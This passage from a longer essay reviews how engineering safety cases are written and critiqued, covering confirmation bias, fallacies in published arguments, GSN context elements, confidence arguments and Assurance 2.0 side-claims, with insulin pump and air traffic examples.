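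Supporters of safety cases have little better evidence. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review, written by the consultancy Vectra for the British regulator, that found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, no one had thought about the operations so systematically before writing one. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and a company that has spent a lot on a safety case may well believe it was useful even if it wasn't.

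Three researchers at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation began, reached a similar conclusion about the evidence as a whole after years of developing safety case methods. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence that safety cases are valuable "poor". The main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which people described their own practice. Habli and colleagues warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy.

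They do not conclude that safety cases fail. The effect of any safety activity is hard to measure because accidents are rare, projects differ, and no company will pay to do the same safety work twice just to compare the results. They think it is more useful to ask whether, where and how safety cases do better than the alternatives. They want researchers to write down rival explanations of how producing a safety case affects the people who do it, including unfavourable ones, and then observe real projects to see which fits. One favourable explanation is that the work helps engineers understand their system better. Leveson's account of confirmation bias would be an obvious rival.

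### Changing the process

Habli and colleagues accept as credible the criticism that safety cases risk confirmation bias. They reject another common objection, that companies only produce safety cases at the end of development, when it is too late to change the design. Under the methods developed at York and Adelard in the 1990s, companies were supposed to write the safety case alongside the design. But Leveson is criticizing what companies do in practice, and Rae, who disagrees with her on much else, conceded that there were many retrospective safety cases. He thought that the defence "But that's not proper use of safety cases" grew weaker with each one.

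Hawkins, one of the three York researchers, later tried to deal with both problems. He lists the main weaknesses of current practice as confirmation bias, writing safety cases after the fact, and treating them as paperwork. In his method, the author pauses after each level of the argument to look for challenges and must deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers examine the result, possibly several times during development, and the company updates the safety case as the system or its use changes.

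His worked example is also an infusion pump for insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The strategy is to address the "identified credible hazards", which a context element defines as those in the hazard log. Three goals follow, covering low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. At this point the argument has the same gap as the hazard-list diagram, since nothing supports the assumption that the log is complete. Hawkins says elsewhere in the paper that a safety case must demonstrate that all the hazards have been identified, so the search for challenges ought to reveal this gap. Someone might ask about electric shock, or about what happens when a patient with poor eyesight misreads the display.

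Raising challenges early in the design is an improvement, because the pump can still be changed and there is less finished work to defend. The method may not overcome the bias, however, because the people who propose a claim may also write the challenges to it. They could record several easy challenges, answer them all and miss the important one. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified example and does not compare it with ordinary practice, so there is no measurement yet of how many false assumptions it would catch.

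### What survives of the objection

Leveson has not shown that safety cases lead to more accidents, or that prescriptive regulation is free of bias. Her conclusion that regulators should stop relying on arguments for safety goes further than her evidence. But the replies do not refute her claim that an author with a conclusion to defend has little reason to test the assumptions that support it. Wilkinson, Rae and the York researchers all accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Haddon-Cave's 2017 speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, lists "prior assumptions of safety" among the failings of British military safety cases.

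An author could satisfy a rule that requires support for assumptions by citing the minutes of a hazard workshop as evidence that the hazard list is complete. The minutes might show only that a group of engineers met and agreed on a list. The evidence would be much better if people with no stake in the project had spent a week looking for missing hazards and recorded what they tried. Reviewers can go further and write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, as outside reviewers later did for one of Google DeepMind's AI safety cases.

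## What reviewers found in published arguments and in their context boxes

Leveson's objection is about what people are likely to do when they write a safety case. Five years before she published it, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reviewed three real safety cases for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). They found faulty reasoning in all three, although the two people who read the cases seldom picked out the same faults. Patrick Graydon, then at Mälardalen University in Sweden, later studied the context elements of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which are meant for background information, and found that people also use them to assert things that could be false. The current GSN standard includes an optional way for reviewers to record objections to such assertions.

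### Three safety cases and two readers

Greenwell and two colleagues worked at the University of Virginia, and the fourth reviewer, Michael Holloway, worked at NASA. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that a reader could follow without expert knowledge. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One of these supported a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was a preliminary study covering the airspace of all the member states. The third was a Swiss proposal to bury radioactive waste in a rock formation called the Opalinus Clay, which, according to the proposal, would stay stable enough for at least ten million years.

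Two members of the team independently read each argument and marked every step that seemed faulty. They then compared their comments and agreed on which ones described real fallacies, or errors of reasoning. They did not try to find out whether the systems were safe.

| Safety case | What they read | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
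| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of prose | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two readers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. Even that overstates their agreement, because 15 of the 29 fallacies in the first safety case were repetitions of a single bad inference. Reader A marked it four times and then stopped, while Reader B marked it every time. If those repetitions count as one fault, the first safety case had 15 different faults, and this was the only one that both readers noticed. Each reader also marked two passages in that safety case as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages.

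Both readers probably missed some of the same faults. In the whole-airspace study, Reader B found 4 of the 10 faults that Reader A found. If Reader B found the same 40% of all the faults, Reader B's total of 8 implies that there were about 20. The two readers found 14 between them, so both would have missed about six. This is a rough estimate, since the two readers tended to notice different kinds of fault. They may also have disagreed partly because what counts as a "fallacy" was a matter of taste. Either way, a regulator who relies on one reviewer to find unsupported premises will probably miss many of them.

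### What the faulty steps took for granted

The first safety case repeatedly supported claims with evidence for something else. In one step, EUROCONTROL claimed that "there is sufficient direct evidence of [flight crew] training design validity". Four goals supported this claim, but only one concerned whether the design was valid. The other three were that various aspects of the training programme had been specified.

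The step assumes that a specified programme is a good one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the programme sets out its syllabus in full but never covers what a crew should do when an altimeter fails. The goals about specification would all be true, and a reviewer could find the documents in order, but crews would still lack training they need when aircraft fly closer together than before.

The readers may have judged this safety case too harshly. They read only the GSN version in an appendix, while the main text was prose, so the missing reasons may have been elsewhere in the document. But people use such diagrams to follow the argument, and anyone who relied on this one would have found no reason to think the training was valid.

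In the whole-airspace study, both readers objected that neither of its two arguments covered what happens between regions, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region. One argument divided the airspace into regions and the other relied on a common set of rules. Both needed an explicit premise about boundaries, because two aircraft could collide at a boundary even if every region followed the rules.

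Both readers thought the Opalinus Clay argument was the most convincing of the three, but it also had unsupported premises. It described its treatment of uncertainties as "pessimistic or conservative" but gave no evidence of this. It also assumed that people who might disturb the waste in future would have present-day or moderately better technology, which is a bold assumption over ten million years, although Greenwell and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how anyone could avoid it. More practically, they suggested listing some of the scenarios that the expert panel had rejected for analysis and explaining why, so that a reader could judge how widely the panel had searched.

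Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies that are likely to occur in safety arguments, drawing on five general lists of fallacies and their own reading. One entry, "arguing from ignorance", applies to the assumption that a hazard list is complete. An author commits this fallacy by writing that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence of any others. The same conclusion is acceptable if the author cites a thorough search that found no others. Asking whether the author cites such a search is a better test than asking whether the statement is in an oval or a rectangle, because it depends on the work that was done to find hazards.

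The list leaves out deliberate deception, which the team assumed safety arguments do not contain, and wishful thinking, which they thought an author would rarely write down. Both omissions seem too charitable in light of the Nimrod inquiry, which found concealed work and a belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway". A reviewer who looked only for faulty steps in the argument would have missed both problems.

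### Six uses for one box

The readers in Virginia looked mainly at how claims support other claims. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, looked at the boxes to the side. He started with the disputed box labelled "Control System Definition", which sits beside the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" in an example from the GSN standard. He found three plausible meanings for it:

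1. The system in operation matches the definition in the document.
2. This is the system that the argument is about.
3. The reader can look in this document for details.

Only the first is a claim that could be false. The effect of the third is unclear, since different readers might look up different things.

Graydon draws on published examples and his own experience to list six things that authors may want a context element to do. He would keep only the first and find other ways to do the rest.

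| Use | What Graydon would do |
|---|---|
| Explain a term | Keep it |
| Link to a document | Allow the link if the document explains a term, and cite evidence as a solution |
| Assert a premise without stating it as a goal | State it as a goal or a justification |
| Give background information | Separate the definitions from the premises |
| Record the circumstances in which the author wrote | Say which meanings those circumstances affect |
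| Keep other boxes short | Accept longer wording |

Graydon's evidence shows that context elements can contain premises. He did not count how often authors use them this way, and he notes that very few examples have been published.

The official guidance did not settle how to read context elements. The standard told authors not to use context for information that supports a claim, but Hawkins and colleagues thought that an author who cites a document implicitly vouches for it. Graydon describes how the two readings together could cause an accident. One reviewer takes a hazard list in a context element as an explanation of a term and checks nothing. A second reviewer, working on another part of the same argument, takes it as a claim that the list is complete and assumes that the first has checked it. The system then enters service with a hazard that nobody has dealt with.

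### A definition and a hidden claim

Graydon proposes limiting context elements to the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its meaning. Readers should judge the argument as if Y replaced X wherever the definition applies. An author may not give the same phrase two meanings in one place or define it in terms of itself.

He tries this on an argument by Hawkins and colleagues that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". One of his context elements defines routine use as following the user's guide to treat the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. After the substitution, the top goal is that the pump is adequately safe when patients follow the guide to treat those conditions. The definition narrows the claim without adding a fact. If patients often ignore the guide, that is a reason to want a broader claim, but it does not make the definition false.

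The original argument also had a context element labelled "List of credible hazards", beside a strategy of arguing over credible hazards. Five goals followed, covering low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reactions. If "credible hazards" means "the hazards on this list", the five goals show only that the pump's makers have dealt with those hazards. As in the earlier two-hazard example, the conclusion also depends on the list being complete, and here the argument relied on the context element for that fact.

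Graydon splits the element into a context and a goal. The context now reads "Identified credible hazards: the hazards listed in the hazard log", which is only a definition. The new goal reads "Hazard log contains all credible hazards". Because it is a goal, a reviewer will expect evidence beneath it. He adds the word "identified" because a reader who sees "credible hazards" may think of every credible hazard, whatever the definition says.

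The same substitution would have helped with the Nimrod. If its safety case had defined "Nimrod" as the aircraft described in the design documents, every claim would have been about an aircraft with intact insulation. The safety case would then have needed a separate claim that the aircraft in service still matched those documents.

An author can follow the rule and still leave the premise it uncovers unsupported. Graydon would accept the claim about the hazard log as a justification instead of a goal, and core GSN allows no evidence under a justification. An author could also put the claim in an assumption oval, as the GSN standard does in its control system example. The premise would still be harder to overlook, because a reviewer can question a full sentence more easily than the words "Hazard list".

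### Steps without reasons

Rushby broadly agrees with Graydon. He writes that the exact meaning of GSN's assumption, justification and context elements is "not well defined". He would prefer to turn any context element that asserts a fact into an assumption or an ordinary premise. That is a bigger change for him than it would be in GSN, because he thinks assumptions need support like any other subclaim.

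He also objects that GSN lets an author leave out the reason for a step. In the control system example, the top goal rests directly on two others. The first is that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated, and the second is that engineers developed the software to the right safety integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorous their work must be. The example has no strategy explaining why these two goals are enough. Strategies are optional in GSN, and so are justifications, which the standard recommends when authors "feel the need". Rushby thinks leaving them out amounts to relying on an unwritten default reason, so two readers may each supply a different one and both be satisfied.

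Adding a justification may not help. The one in this example reads "SIL apportionment is correct and complete", meaning that the engineers gave each part of the system the right integrity level. This claim about their work could be false, and the diagram includes no evidence for it.

### Why authors want context boxes

Context elements save an author from repeating the same details in goal after goal. SCSC says that a claim can be true only in a specified context, and that a context element also covers the argument below the point where the author attaches it. In its main example, the author states at the top that an industrial press is claimed to be safe at one named plant, so every lower goal also concerns that plant. This limit is useful because anyone who moves the press to another site can see that the safety case may no longer apply.

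Graydon's rule keeps this benefit, because a definition can fix the scope, but it makes arguments somewhat longer. A hazard log can list hazards, record their severity and show how far the project has progressed, and one unrestricted context element could cover all three uses. Under the rule, an author might need several elements or longer goals. Graydon considers the extra length acceptable for the sake of clarity, and he is surely right when the premise is as important as the completeness of the hazard list.

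Rushby would go further and remove context elements from the diagram. If they only define terms, a hyperlink from each term to its definition would serve the same purpose with less clutter. In the control system example, 6 of the 22 symbols are context elements.

### What the current standard changed

Version 3 of the standard came out in 2021 and did not adopt Graydon's rule. *Goal structuring notation*, a web page from Adelard, which makes a widely used GSN tool, still describes version 3 as the latest. SCSC says that a contextual statement "makes an assertion". Its guide to converting GSN diagrams into a common data format, *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, turns an explanatory context into an "axiomatic" claim, the label it also gives a justification, but turns a context that cites a document into a plain reference. An author who writes "Hazard list" has therefore made no explicit claim,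 although the argument may need one.

The standard instead offers two optional additions, one of which is a black square that points to a separate argument for trusting part of the diagram. SCSC shows this square on the arrow between a strategy of arguing over all hazards and its hazard list, where Graydon found the hidden claim.

The other is a way to record challenges, which SCSC's working group connects with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. A reviewer draws a dashed arrow from a counter-claim or contrary evidence to whatever it challenges, which can be any element or arrow in the diagram. If the challenge succeeds, a cross goes over the target. The author can respond by challenging the reviewer's challenge.

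Suppose an engineer finds a report of a near miss that matches nothing on the hazard list. The report goes into a circle, with a dashed arrow to the assumption that all hazards have been identified, and a cross marks the assumption as defeated. In the flight crew example, the documents specifying the training exist and contain what is claimed, so challenging them would not address the fault, which is in the step from those documents to the claim that the training is valid. SCSC tells reviewers to challenge the step in such a case, adding a strategy box as a target if there isn't one.

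An objection recorded beside the premise is harder for an author to ignore. But if a diagram contains no challenges, a reader can't tell whether reviewers searched hard and found nothing or never looked. Some authors can't draw challenges with their software. Another GSN tool, gsn2x, fully supports the black squares, but its *Standard support* page lists the challenge notation as "not planned".

The standard also requires more of a critic than of an author. An author may assert without evidence that the hazard list is complete, but a reviewer who counters that it is incomplete must support that claim with an argument and evidence before the challenge is finished.

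## Confidence arguments and assurance deficits

In GSN, an author can declare that a hazard list is complete and leave critics to show otherwise. Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 that authors should have to defend such statements. Their method adds a confidence argument, which explains why a sceptical reader should believe each step, context element and item of evidence in the safety argument. In their hazard-list diagram, the method would replace the assumption with a claim that needs evidence. But that evidence could still be poor, and the new argument depends on another list being complete.

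### Two arguments instead of one

Hawkins and colleagues thought that most safety arguments mixed two kinds of claim. Some claims are about the system, for example that a valve closes when the pressure gets too high. Others are about the work behind the argument, for example that the people who tested the valve were competent. People writing the arguments tended to include anything that might bear on safety, which made the arguments long and rambling. They then left out necessary steps, and reviewers had trouble noticing.

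Under the proposal, every goal in the safety argument must be a claim about the system or its parts. Test reports and design documents may appear there only as evidence or context, and the reasons for trusting them go into the confidence argument. Three kinds of assurance claim point, drawn as small black rectangles on the diagram's lines, show where pieces of the confidence argument attach.

| Claim point | What the author asserts | Example from the hazard-list diagram |
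|---|---|---|
| Asserted inference | The lower claims, if true, are enough to support the higher one | Mitigating hazards 1 and 2 makes the system acceptably safe |
| Asserted context | The information is appropriate and trustworthy | This is the right hazard list, and its compilers did careful work |
| Asserted solution | The evidence is appropriate and trustworthy | The evidence about hazard 1 shows that engineers have mitigated it |

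Information is appropriate if it suits the particular system, application and environment. It is trustworthy if it is free from flaws, and authors usually argue for this by describing the process that produced it. A hazard list for the hospital version of a medical pump might contain no mistakes and still be inappropriate for the home version. A list written for the home version would be appropriate, but it would not be trustworthy if one engineer had written it from memory.

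Hawkins and colleagues require one argument that evidence is trustworthy and another that it is appropriate, because trustworthiness is generally easier to defend. Without the separation, an author might argue only for trustworthiness. In the air traffic safety case, for example, the specifications of flight crew training may have been trustworthy, but they were not appropriate evidence that the training was valid.

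### What the author has to show

For each assertion, the confidence argument must show three things:

1. There are grounds for believing the assertion.
2. The author has identified the assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence.
3. The deficits that remain are too small to cause concern.

The grounds are usually claims about how people worked, such as how they planned the tests or controlled versions of the software. The author keeps breaking these claims down until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document is positive evidence.

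To find the deficits, the author goes through the assertions and asks what might make each one false. Software tests, for example, can mislead because the test cases miss a requirement, the testers use the wrong version, or somebody corrupts the results before the analysis. Each deficit is also a place where evidence against the safety argument might exist. If nobody has checked whether a piece of code can get stuck in an endless loop, a check might support or refute the claim that the code always returns a value, so the author should consider how likely a check is to find such a loop.

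The author can reduce a deficit by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, adding an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or gathering more evidence for the confidence argument. For any deficit that remains, the author argues that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument would hold even if it did. Hawkins and colleagues' template lets the author give either reason alone. That is too lenient, because a 1% chance of having missed a lethal hazard may be "unlikely" and still be unacceptable in a device with thousands of users. They themselves write that the risk depends on both the likelihood of an error and the damage it would do.

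Some deficits are visible only in the argument as a whole. Two lines of evidence may seem independent but rely on the same faulty analysis tool. Risks also add up. If a system has five hazards and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a year, the combined chance is about 1 in 2,000, which may be too high even if each risk seems acceptable alone.

### The insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with their argument about a hypothetical insulin pump. The argument's top level has five claim points: one for the strategy of arguing over hazards, and one each for the design documents, the list of hazards, the description of patients and environments, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". Graydon later rewrote part of the argument.

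They work through the claim point for the design documents. These documents matter because an argument about the documented pump may not apply to the real one. One deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the documents. They answer that nobody has reported such a fault, and that testing the finished pump would reveal any errors. Another deficit is that patients might alter their pumps. They answer that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's internal checks would probably detect it.

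The testing and the internal checks are good answers because they could reveal a problem that nobody expected. The lack of reports is a poor answer unless somebody has looked for tampering. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists tampering by patients at home as a hazard in its guidance for manufacturers, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). In a later version of the example, Hawkins cites tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof, which is much better evidence than a lack of reports.

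The method is more revealing one level down, where the argument covers overdoses from the extra insulin that patients take with meals. The argument divides these infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and the definitions may not make clear which group includes an infusion that an attacker triggers, even though the two groups seem to cover every possibility. If engineers working on commanded infusions considered only patients' mistakes, and those working on uncommanded infusions considered only malfunctions, nobody would deal with the attack. Having to defend the definitions gives the author a reason to notice this gap.

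Hawkins and colleagues state that there must be sufficient confidence that the list of hazards is "complete and correct". They do not write that part of the confidence argument, although it is more important than the part about the word processor.

### Repairing the hazard-list diagram

Hawkins and colleagues redraw the hazard-list diagram with claim points and leave out assumption A1, which says that the list is complete and correct. Whoever writes the safety argument now has to defend that claim at the claim point beside the context element "Hazard list".

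Hawkins's later paper supplies part of this defence for the pump. It argues that the process for finding hazards was rigorous and clearly defined, that qualified people followed it, and that others reviewed the result thoroughly. The repair below combines this argument with the 2011 template, and some of its details are invented.

| What the author must show | Possible support | What could still be wrong |
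|---|---|---|
| The list is appropriate | It names the current design, use and environment | Engineers changed the design after compiling the list |
| There are grounds for trusting it | Qualified people followed a rigorous process, and others reviewed the list | The compilers and reviewers had the same blind spot |
| The author has identified the deficits | A record shows who looked for gaps and how | They missed a gap |
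| The remaining deficits are acceptable | Accident reports on similar systems reveal no unlisted hazard | The system has a new kind of hazard |

The repaired argument improves on an assumption oval because a reviewer can ask more specific questions about it. Where a reviewer of A1 could only ask how the author knew, a reviewer can now ask who attended the hazard workshop, whether anyone who maintains the system was there, and which accident reports the attendees read.

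The author can't easily dismiss a gap in the list as unimportant, because the whole conclusion depends on the list. A design change could reduce that dependence. For example, a pump that stopped when it exceeded an hourly insulin limit would prevent some overdoses from causes that nobody had listed. But the limit would not protect a patient who was allergic to the pump's materials, so the author would still have to show that the list was unlikely to be missing hazards.

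In Hawkins's 2025 example, experience with earlier pumps reveals that the three-hazard log omits allergic reactions, and Hawkins adds them to the log and the safety argument. Electric shock is still missing, even though the 2011 example included it and the FDA lists it. The example is deliberately simple and does not describe a real pump, but a real log could have the same gap even if qualified people had followed a rigorous process and others had reviewed their work. Experience with other pumps revealed the missing allergy hazard in the example, but claims about the quality of the process would not have.

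The FDA's guidance gives manufacturers good reason to look for such outside evidence. It recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, which it says is often called a "confidence case", and cites the 2011 paper as further reading. It also advises manufacturers to consult published literature, complaints, recalls and injury reports for similar pumps. FDA reviewers compare safety cases with data from pumps already on the market, so manufacturers can't control all the evidence reviewers see. The recommendations are not binding, and market data will be less useful for a product unlike any before it.

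### Where the repaired argument stops

The rule for when to stop looking for grounds sets a low standard, which even the minutes of a hazard workshop would meet. The author therefore has to make up for weak grounds by dealing honestly with the assurance deficits.

That part of the argument has the same structure as the original diagram, with deficits in place of hazards, and the same gap. The template gives the author a strategy of arguing over each identified deficit, with a context element that lists them. If the author overlooked a deficit, everything said about the listed ones could be true and the confidence argument would still fail. The template does include a goal of showing that the author has identified the deficits, so a reviewer can see whether anything supports it. The author could defend this goal with another confidence argument, and that one with another, without end.

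Further layers are worth adding only if they bring new information. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 20% chance that a workshop missed a serious hazard. An independent team then searches for missed hazards, using a method that would find one three times out of four, and finds none. The chance that the workshop missed one falls to about 6%. If the original participants instead write a report explaining how careful they were, the chance hardly changes from 20%.

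The 2011 method does not require an independent team. The person who wrote the safety argument may also write the confidence argument, and must argue that the remaining deficits are acceptable. Leveson's objection applies to this task as much as to writing the safety argument. Hawkins's later method adds independent review and treats a confidence argument as one possible response to a challenge. The author may instead rebut the challenge, change the design or the safety argument, write an argument about operation, or arrange monitoring.

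### Claims about operation

Designers can't know before a system enters service whether people will use and maintain it as expected. They often refer loosely to "standard operating procedures" or record the matter as an assumption. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) instead adds operational claim points, which use the same black rectangle but lead to a separate argument with evidence from the system's operation.

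In their version of the insulin pump, the safety argument holds only if patients' use stays close to the definition of routine use. In hospitals, the evidence is procedures and audit reports. At home, patients receive training, then check-ups every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve months for established ones. The hazard list has both kinds of claim point, so the designers must show that they searched well for hazards before the pump went on sale, and there must be an operational argument that people will identify new ones afterwards. Hawkins's 2025 paper suggests a reporting process that users know about and have the tools to use.

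For the Nimrod's hot-air duct, an operational claim point would have required evidence of what crews did in flight. But such evidence arrives late. An established patient could misuse a pump for almost a year before the next check-up, and users can report a new hazard only after they have encountered it. An operational argument could set a threshold in advance for when somebody must act, as Leveson's leading indicators do.

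Authors can also support an operational claim with documents that describe only what should happen. Fenn and colleagues give the example of an airliner whose emergency chutes deploy when someone opens a door, unless the crew has switched the door to manual. Their argument that crews will switch the doors to manual on normal flights relies on a training manual and a plan for simulated practice. These show that the airline intends to train its crews, but not how often crews forget. A count of chutes deployed by accident at the gate would be better evidence. Their argument about maintaining the chutes is stronger because it includes an audit report.

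Fenn and colleagues present the idea through examples and plan to evaluate it with designers and operators.

### Experience in use

There is little evidence that confidence arguments help reviewers find false premises. Hawkins and colleagues report that, in their "preliminary experience", arguments were clearer and the core safety argument was smaller, but they give no measurements. The core argument necessarily became smaller because they moved material out of it.

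The total amount of argument may well grow. The original hazard-list diagram has five goals. Apart from A1, it also has two inferences, a context element and an item of evidence to defend. The templates require three claims for each inference. They require six each for the context and the evidence, because the author must argue appropriateness and trustworthiness separately. That makes 18 new claims before the author breaks any of them down. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), which favours numerical estimates instead, warns that the approach may lead to complex confidence cases.

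Hawkins and colleagues accept that someone writing a large safety case may not be able to defend every assertion, and they would give priority to those that matter most for reducing risk. This is sensible, but a writer who misjudges which assertions matter most could leave a decisive premise undefended.

*Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments* (Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, 2015) describes a larger test, which used a university's draft safety case for a pump that delivers pain relief. The draft had more than 600 elements, 96 of them claims. A review found 127 reasons for doubt. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński addressed some by correcting the safety argument, some by adding confidence arguments and some by doing both. The number is not typical, because the draft was deliberately incomplete and rarely explained its inferences.

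The doubts fell into groups that resembled the three kinds of claim point. This surprised Jarzębowicz and Wardziński. They had started from a different classification, so the result gives some independent support to the one in the 2011 paper. But the reviewer found the doubts before anyone wrote a confidence argument, and searching freely worked better than following the original checklist, so much of the benefit may come from looking for faults, whatever form the answers take. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński also found it harder to give readers a combined view when the safety and confidence arguments are separate, and preferred to attach the reasons for confidence directly to each step.

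Few practitioners seem to prepare confidence arguments. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments. All had relied on review and 12 had recorded specific doubts about an argument, but only three had prepared confidence arguments. The interviewers recruited people through their professional networks and asked open questions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

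In the same interviews, thirteen people named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence by any method, and nine wondered how they could trust the assessment itself. These concerns may explain why take-up is low. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments on methods of this kind, but no one appears to have published one on confidence arguments. A confidence argument might help reviewers find a false premise, or it might reassure them so that they stop looking.

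### Whether completeness belongs in the safety argument

The separation also makes it possible to put a decisive premise in the wrong document. Rushby describes confidence claims as additions that strengthen a step. His example comes from the guidelines for aircraft software, which require developers to show that the software requirements match what the wider system needs. The requirements must also be verifiable. Requirements that are hard to verify might still be correct, but there would be less reason to believe they are. The completeness of a hazard list is different, because the safety argument fails if the list omits a serious hazard.

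Hawkins and colleagues' rule is that the safety argument should consist of claims about the system. "The system has no serious hazards except those on the list" is such a claim, so it could be a goal in the safety argument. The claims about the workshop and its participants would then go in the confidence argument, as reasons to trust the evidence for that goal. Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, took a similar view three years later when he made the completeness of a hazard log a goal. Hawkins's 2025 paper says that the main argument should show that all the hazards have been identified, but its pump example uses a confidence argument to show this.

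Where an author states a premise matters because readers should be able to follow the safety argument on its own, and because an author short of time may leave parts of the confidence argument unwritten. Someone who read only the main diagram of the repaired example would see two mitigated hazards, a list and a black rectangle. That much detail is enough for a minor premise, such as that a word processor did not corrupt a file. If a premise could overturn the conclusion, the author should state it in the safety argument, where every reader will see it.

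## Assurance 2.0: turning the conditions of each step into claims that need support

A confidence argument can leave a decisive premise outside the main safety argument, where a hurried reader may miss it. Assurance 2.0 puts such premises back into the main argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed the method in *Assurance 2.0* as a stricter version of Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Robin Bloomfield worked at Adelard, where CAE began, and at City, University of London. John Rushby worked at SRI International, a research institute in California. An author who splits a claim into subclaims also writes a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the subclaims are enough. If the side-claim is false, the step fails. The 2020 paper expected authors to support side-claims with evidence. Later papers also let an author declare a side-claim an assumption, in which case an error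 may go unnoticed unless somebody challenges it.

### The building blocks

In most notations an author can write any kind of step. Bloomfield and Rushby think this leaves authors with a "bewilderment of choice", and they originally allowed only five kinds of step, which they call building blocks.

| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a general claim precise | "The light is OK" becomes "The light works now and will keep working for a specified time" |
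| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about a different property or model | "The tests covered the code to the required level" supports "The code has no unreachable parts" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list | One subclaim for each hazard, component or period of time |
| Calculation | Works out a value from the values in the subclaims | The failure rate of a system from the rates of its parts |
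| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it contains | A test report supports a claim about the tests that engineers ran |

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) count a sixth block, the exact defeater, which turns a claim into its negation.

The steps should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if everything offered in support of it is true. Many steps in ordinary safety arguments are inductive, meaning that their subclaims make the parent claim more likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want arguments to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They reason that an inductive step is either a fallacy or missing a subclaim, and that the missing subclaim may hide a danger.

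Bloomfield and Rushby show how this requirement can expose weaknesses that a reader content with "strong evidence of reliability" might miss. In their example, an analyst wants to conclude that a system is reliable because it "Passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count, so the claim has to become "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures", where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act. The analyst also needs a side-claim that the statistical model linking tests to reliability is valid and was applied correctly.

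### Why a side-claim is one more premise

When a safety argument deals with a system's hazards one at a time, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a side-claim that engineers have identified all the hazards and that the argument covers them all, "both individually and in combination".

The assumption in the earlier hazard-list diagram covered only the first part. An insulin pump with two listed hazards, a blocked tube and a flat battery, shows why the second matters. An alarm warns the patient of a blocked tube, and the pump's display warns of a low battery well in advance. Each warning may be adequate alone. But if the patient misses the display and the battery runs down, the alarm can't sound when the tube blocks.

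The logical form of the step is:

side-claim implies (subclaims imply parent claim)

This is equivalent to:

(side-claim AND subclaims) implies parent claim

Both formulas rule out only the situation in which the side-claim and all the subclaims are true but the parent claim is false, so they mean the same thing. The second formula joins the side-claim to the subclaims with an ordinary "and", so the side-claim is logically one more premise. An author could move it among the subclaims without changing the argument.

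Bloomfield and Rushby keep side-claims separate because conditions such as completeness and independence are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers benefit from finding them in one place. This also settles where to state a decisive premise, which confidence arguments left open. The completeness of the hazard list appears as a full sentence in the main argument, and the top claim depends on it.

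Under this rule, the Nimrod safety case would have had to state its premise that leaking pipes and couplings were the only important way for fuel to reach the dry bay.

### When a side-claim may stand as an assumption

The papers vary in how much support they demand. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote of an argument about software testing that the side-claim "will need to be supported by evidence". An author could leave a gap during development by adding the side-claim "something missing here" as a reminder until somebody replaced it.

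The 2024 paper gives the author more freedom: a side-claim may have its own supporting argument, become the top claim of a separate case, or be "left unsupported as an explicit assumption". In the report *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022, updated 2024), Bloomfield and Rushby state that every branch of a complete argument must end in evidence or, exceptionally, a calculation, but they add in a footnote that a branch ending in an assumption also counts as complete.

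The consequences are clearest in the rules for Clarissa, a set of software tools that they developed with Honeywell and others. The software labels each claim true, false or unsupported, and carries the labels up to the top claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out the rules. A defeater is a recorded reason why something in the argument might be wrong. The table applies the rules to the side-claim "All hazards have been identified", assuming there are no problems elsewhere in the argument.

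| What the author or reviewer does | Label on the top claim | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The author leaves the side-claim bare | Unsupported | Nothing yet, because the argument is unfinished |
| The author supports it with evidence | True | Whether the evidence shows that the list is complete |
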